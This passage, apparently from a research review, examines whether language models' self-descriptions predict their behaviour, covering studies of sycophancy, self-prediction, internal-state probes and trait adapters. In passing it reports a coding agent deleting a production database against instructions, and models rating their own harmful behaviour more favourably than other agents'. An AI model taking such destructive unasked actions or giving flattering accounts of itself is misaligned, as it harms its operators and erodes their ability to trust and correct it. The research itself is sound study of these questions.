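For responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched the model judges' ratings (0.53) better than the human judges' ratings (0.18). The difference is barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive, but it is still a reason to use human observers when checking an adjective profile. A model judge and the model it rates may share a standard for how a good assistant sounds, and they would then agree for reasons that have little to do with the rated model's behaviour.

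### Prediction of conduct

*The Personality Illusion* compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. Twelve instruction-tuned models filled in the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire. They also played a card game that rewards and punishes risk, associated words with social groups, stated their confidence in factual answers and then reconsidered that confidence, and answered moral dilemmas before and after seeing a user's contrary opinion. Each model completed all the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with repeated runs under different system prompts and temperatures.

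About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50%. So a higher agreeableness score might go with more sycophancy in one model and less in another. The largest Qwen model was the exception, with 82% of its associations in the same direction as in people.

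Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-rated agreeableness sharply but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user. So when a new system prompt changes a model's profile, that is not evidence that its behaviour has changed too.

Most of the same researchers later asked whether the Big Five were too broad to predict specific acts. In people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific act, while a stated intention to do that act correlates at about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about both traits and intentions, for example whether they see themselves as cautious and whether they intend to flip cards carefully in a game. Each model answered the questions and did the task both in one conversation, where it could refer back to its answers, and in separate conversations.

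The Big Five predicted nothing even in a shared conversation. Of 88 tests, 3 were significant, and only 1 of those went in the expected direction. If the true correlation had been 0.20, about 27 of the tests should have succeeded, given roughly 54 runs in each. The more specific questions did much better, as the average correlations show:

| Task | Specific question about | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
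|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative figures for bias mean that models whose answers showed more determination to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared once the model could no longer see its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had influenced the behaviour, and that a model asked to evaluate a way of acting tends to adopt it. When the questions and the behavioural tests were in separate conversations, only 2 of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive link overall.

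Scoring adjectives has the advantage that the model's self-description can't influence its behaviour in the task, because the researcher can read the probabilities and discard the prompt before the task begins. But Goldberg's adjectives are as broad as the questionnaire items that failed to predict behaviour. A prompt such as "When I play a game with real money, I am very" would tie them to a situation, though it would then measure something less like a personality trait.

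Both studies looked at whether changes in a model's self-description from run to run correlated with changes in its behaviour. Such a correlation is hard to detect in a stable model, whose answers and behaviour vary little between runs. Neither study shows whether a model that scores high on conscientiousness behaves more conscientiously than one that scores low, which is what most people would want a profile for.

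The failures listed in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* also leave open whether a model's profile predicts its behaviour. Nearly all of the paper's 22 models described themselves as knowledgeable, which the paper contrasts with a lawyer's brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. It also describes a coding agent running on Claude that deleted a company's production database in April 2026, despite instructions never to run destructive commands unasked. These incidents come from court records and news reports, not from tests of the models. They show that a system can fail in ways at odds with its self-description, but not how often this happens or whether models that describe themselves as less careful fail more.

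### Self-knowledge or knowledge of assistants

Even if an adjective profile predicts behaviour, it might describe assistants in general, and so fit the model only to the extent that the model is a typical one. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 model configurations did certain things in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

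Across nine sets of tests, a model's predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour, and its predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.16. Showing the models the exact test questions raised these figures to 0.24 and 0.28. Other models' self-reports correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour, at 0.35. The larger commercial models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

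Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

A researcher might subtract a model's adjective scores for "a capable AI assistant" from its scores for "I" to isolate what is distinctive about the model. If adjectives work like the predictions above, much of the difference will reflect a bias towards flattering self-descriptions. The generic scores are more useful as a competing predictor. A model's adjective profile for "I" should predict its behaviour better than its profile of AI assistants does, and better than another model's profile of itself. Otherwise there is no reason to think that the word "I" added any information.

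The study also found that when models compared two situations instead of estimating a rate, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a comparison doesn't require a model to admit to anything. This result is more encouraging for adjectives because log-probabilities are also relative, although "careless" is still an unflattering self-description.

### Ratings and internal states

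A model's self-description could reflect something inside the model even if it doesn't predict behaviour. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined this for four passing states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state they built a probe, which measures how far the model's internal activity lies in the direction that separates, say, happy replies from sad ones. Pushing the activity along this direction made replies noticeably happier, so the probes captured something real about how the models wrote.

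Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns, and after every turn the researchers asked it to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They calculated each rating from the probabilities of the ten digits instead of using a written answer.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even where the association was significant and positive, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. When the researchers read the probe after the question, just before the model answered, it explained 13.6%. The question itself shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the change was not specific to questions about feelings.

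The ratings were not specific either. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of the user. Pushing a model's internal activity towards happiness usually raised its happiness rating, so the ratings weren't arbitrary, but Martorell and Bianchi advise against treating them as measurements of the model's state before it was asked the question.

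Like other questions, an adjective prompt may change what it is meant to measure. This matters more for passing states than for lasting traits, which should persist when the topic changes. The same two checks for specificity apply here. A conscientiousness score should correlate more strongly with a probe for conscientiousness than with probes for the other four traits, and scores from prompts about "I" should differ from scores from prompts about the user. The second check requires one extra set of prompts and no access to the model's internal activity.

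### Traits installed on purpose

Self-descriptions predict behaviour much better when someone has deliberately given the model a trait. Serapio-García and colleagues used the trait-adjective prompts described earlier to set a trait at different levels. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the instructed level had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire score. The instructions also changed the social media posts that the most capable models wrote.

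That seems to conflict with *The Personality Illusion*, in which similar instructions changed self-ratings but not behaviour. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model that has just read "extremely talkative" can easily sound outgoing in a post, but tone matters less when it decides how many cards to turn over or whether to stand by a moral judgement. An adjective profile might therefore predict a model's tone but not much about its decisions.

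*Persona Cartography* trained ten adapters, small sets of extra weights that each raise or lower one Big Five trait, and added them to Llama 3.1 8B. All ten changed the model's answers on TRAIT, the multiple-choice test described earlier, and how strongly a judging model rated the trait in its writing. Each adapter affected its own trait more than the other four. Adapters also changed behaviour outside personality tests. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration when a puzzle has no solution, and an adapter that lowered neuroticism reduced this, while one that raised neuroticism made it worse.

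This is the best evidence that self-description and behaviour can change together. But the models were trained both to act in line with a trait and to identify with it, so the training partly explains the agreement. TRAIT is also an imperfect measure of self-description, because its questions are about what to do in a situation. A further limitation is that the judge was another language model.

Some behavioural effects differed from what the trait's name would suggest. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more willing to carry out harmful requests, although a disagreeable assistant might be expected to refuse more. The researchers defined agreeableness to include both compliance and concern for others, and concern seems to have mattered more. A user would be unable to tell from an "agreeable" score, even a perfectly accurate one, whether the model would show compliance or concern for others.

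Some models can describe a tendency after being trained on the behaviour, which is better evidence of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes several such experiments. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described their predisposition as "risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice, and it could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and that they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed.

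So a model's self-description can contain information about that particular model. This finding is hard to extend from installed traits to default ones, because training in a trait gives a model one strong, recent and narrow tendency, whereas an ordinary assistant's character comes from a huge mixture of examples. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved predictions of that behaviour but also changed it, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training. The improvement did not carry over widely to other behaviours.

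Installed traits also cover a much wider range than default ones, which makes any correlation look stronger. Suppose adapters spread models so widely on conscientiousness that the trait score correlates at 0.80 with careful behaviour. If unmodified models vary only a quarter as much and everything else stays the same, the correlation among them falls to about 0.32. The adjective score would be just as accurate for any given model, but the differences between models would be small compared with the noise.

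Adapters are still a sensible place to start. If an adapter makes a model's work visibly more careless but doesn't raise the probability of "careless" after "I am very", the adjective method has failed an easy test. If the probability does rise, the next step is to score unmodified models and have people who don't know the scores rate the models' behaviour. With 25 models, as in the study by Contreras, only a correlation of about 0.40 or more is statistically significant. A researcher would need about 194 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, which is roughly the highest found between broad traits and behaviour in people, and many of those would be closely related models from the same few developers.
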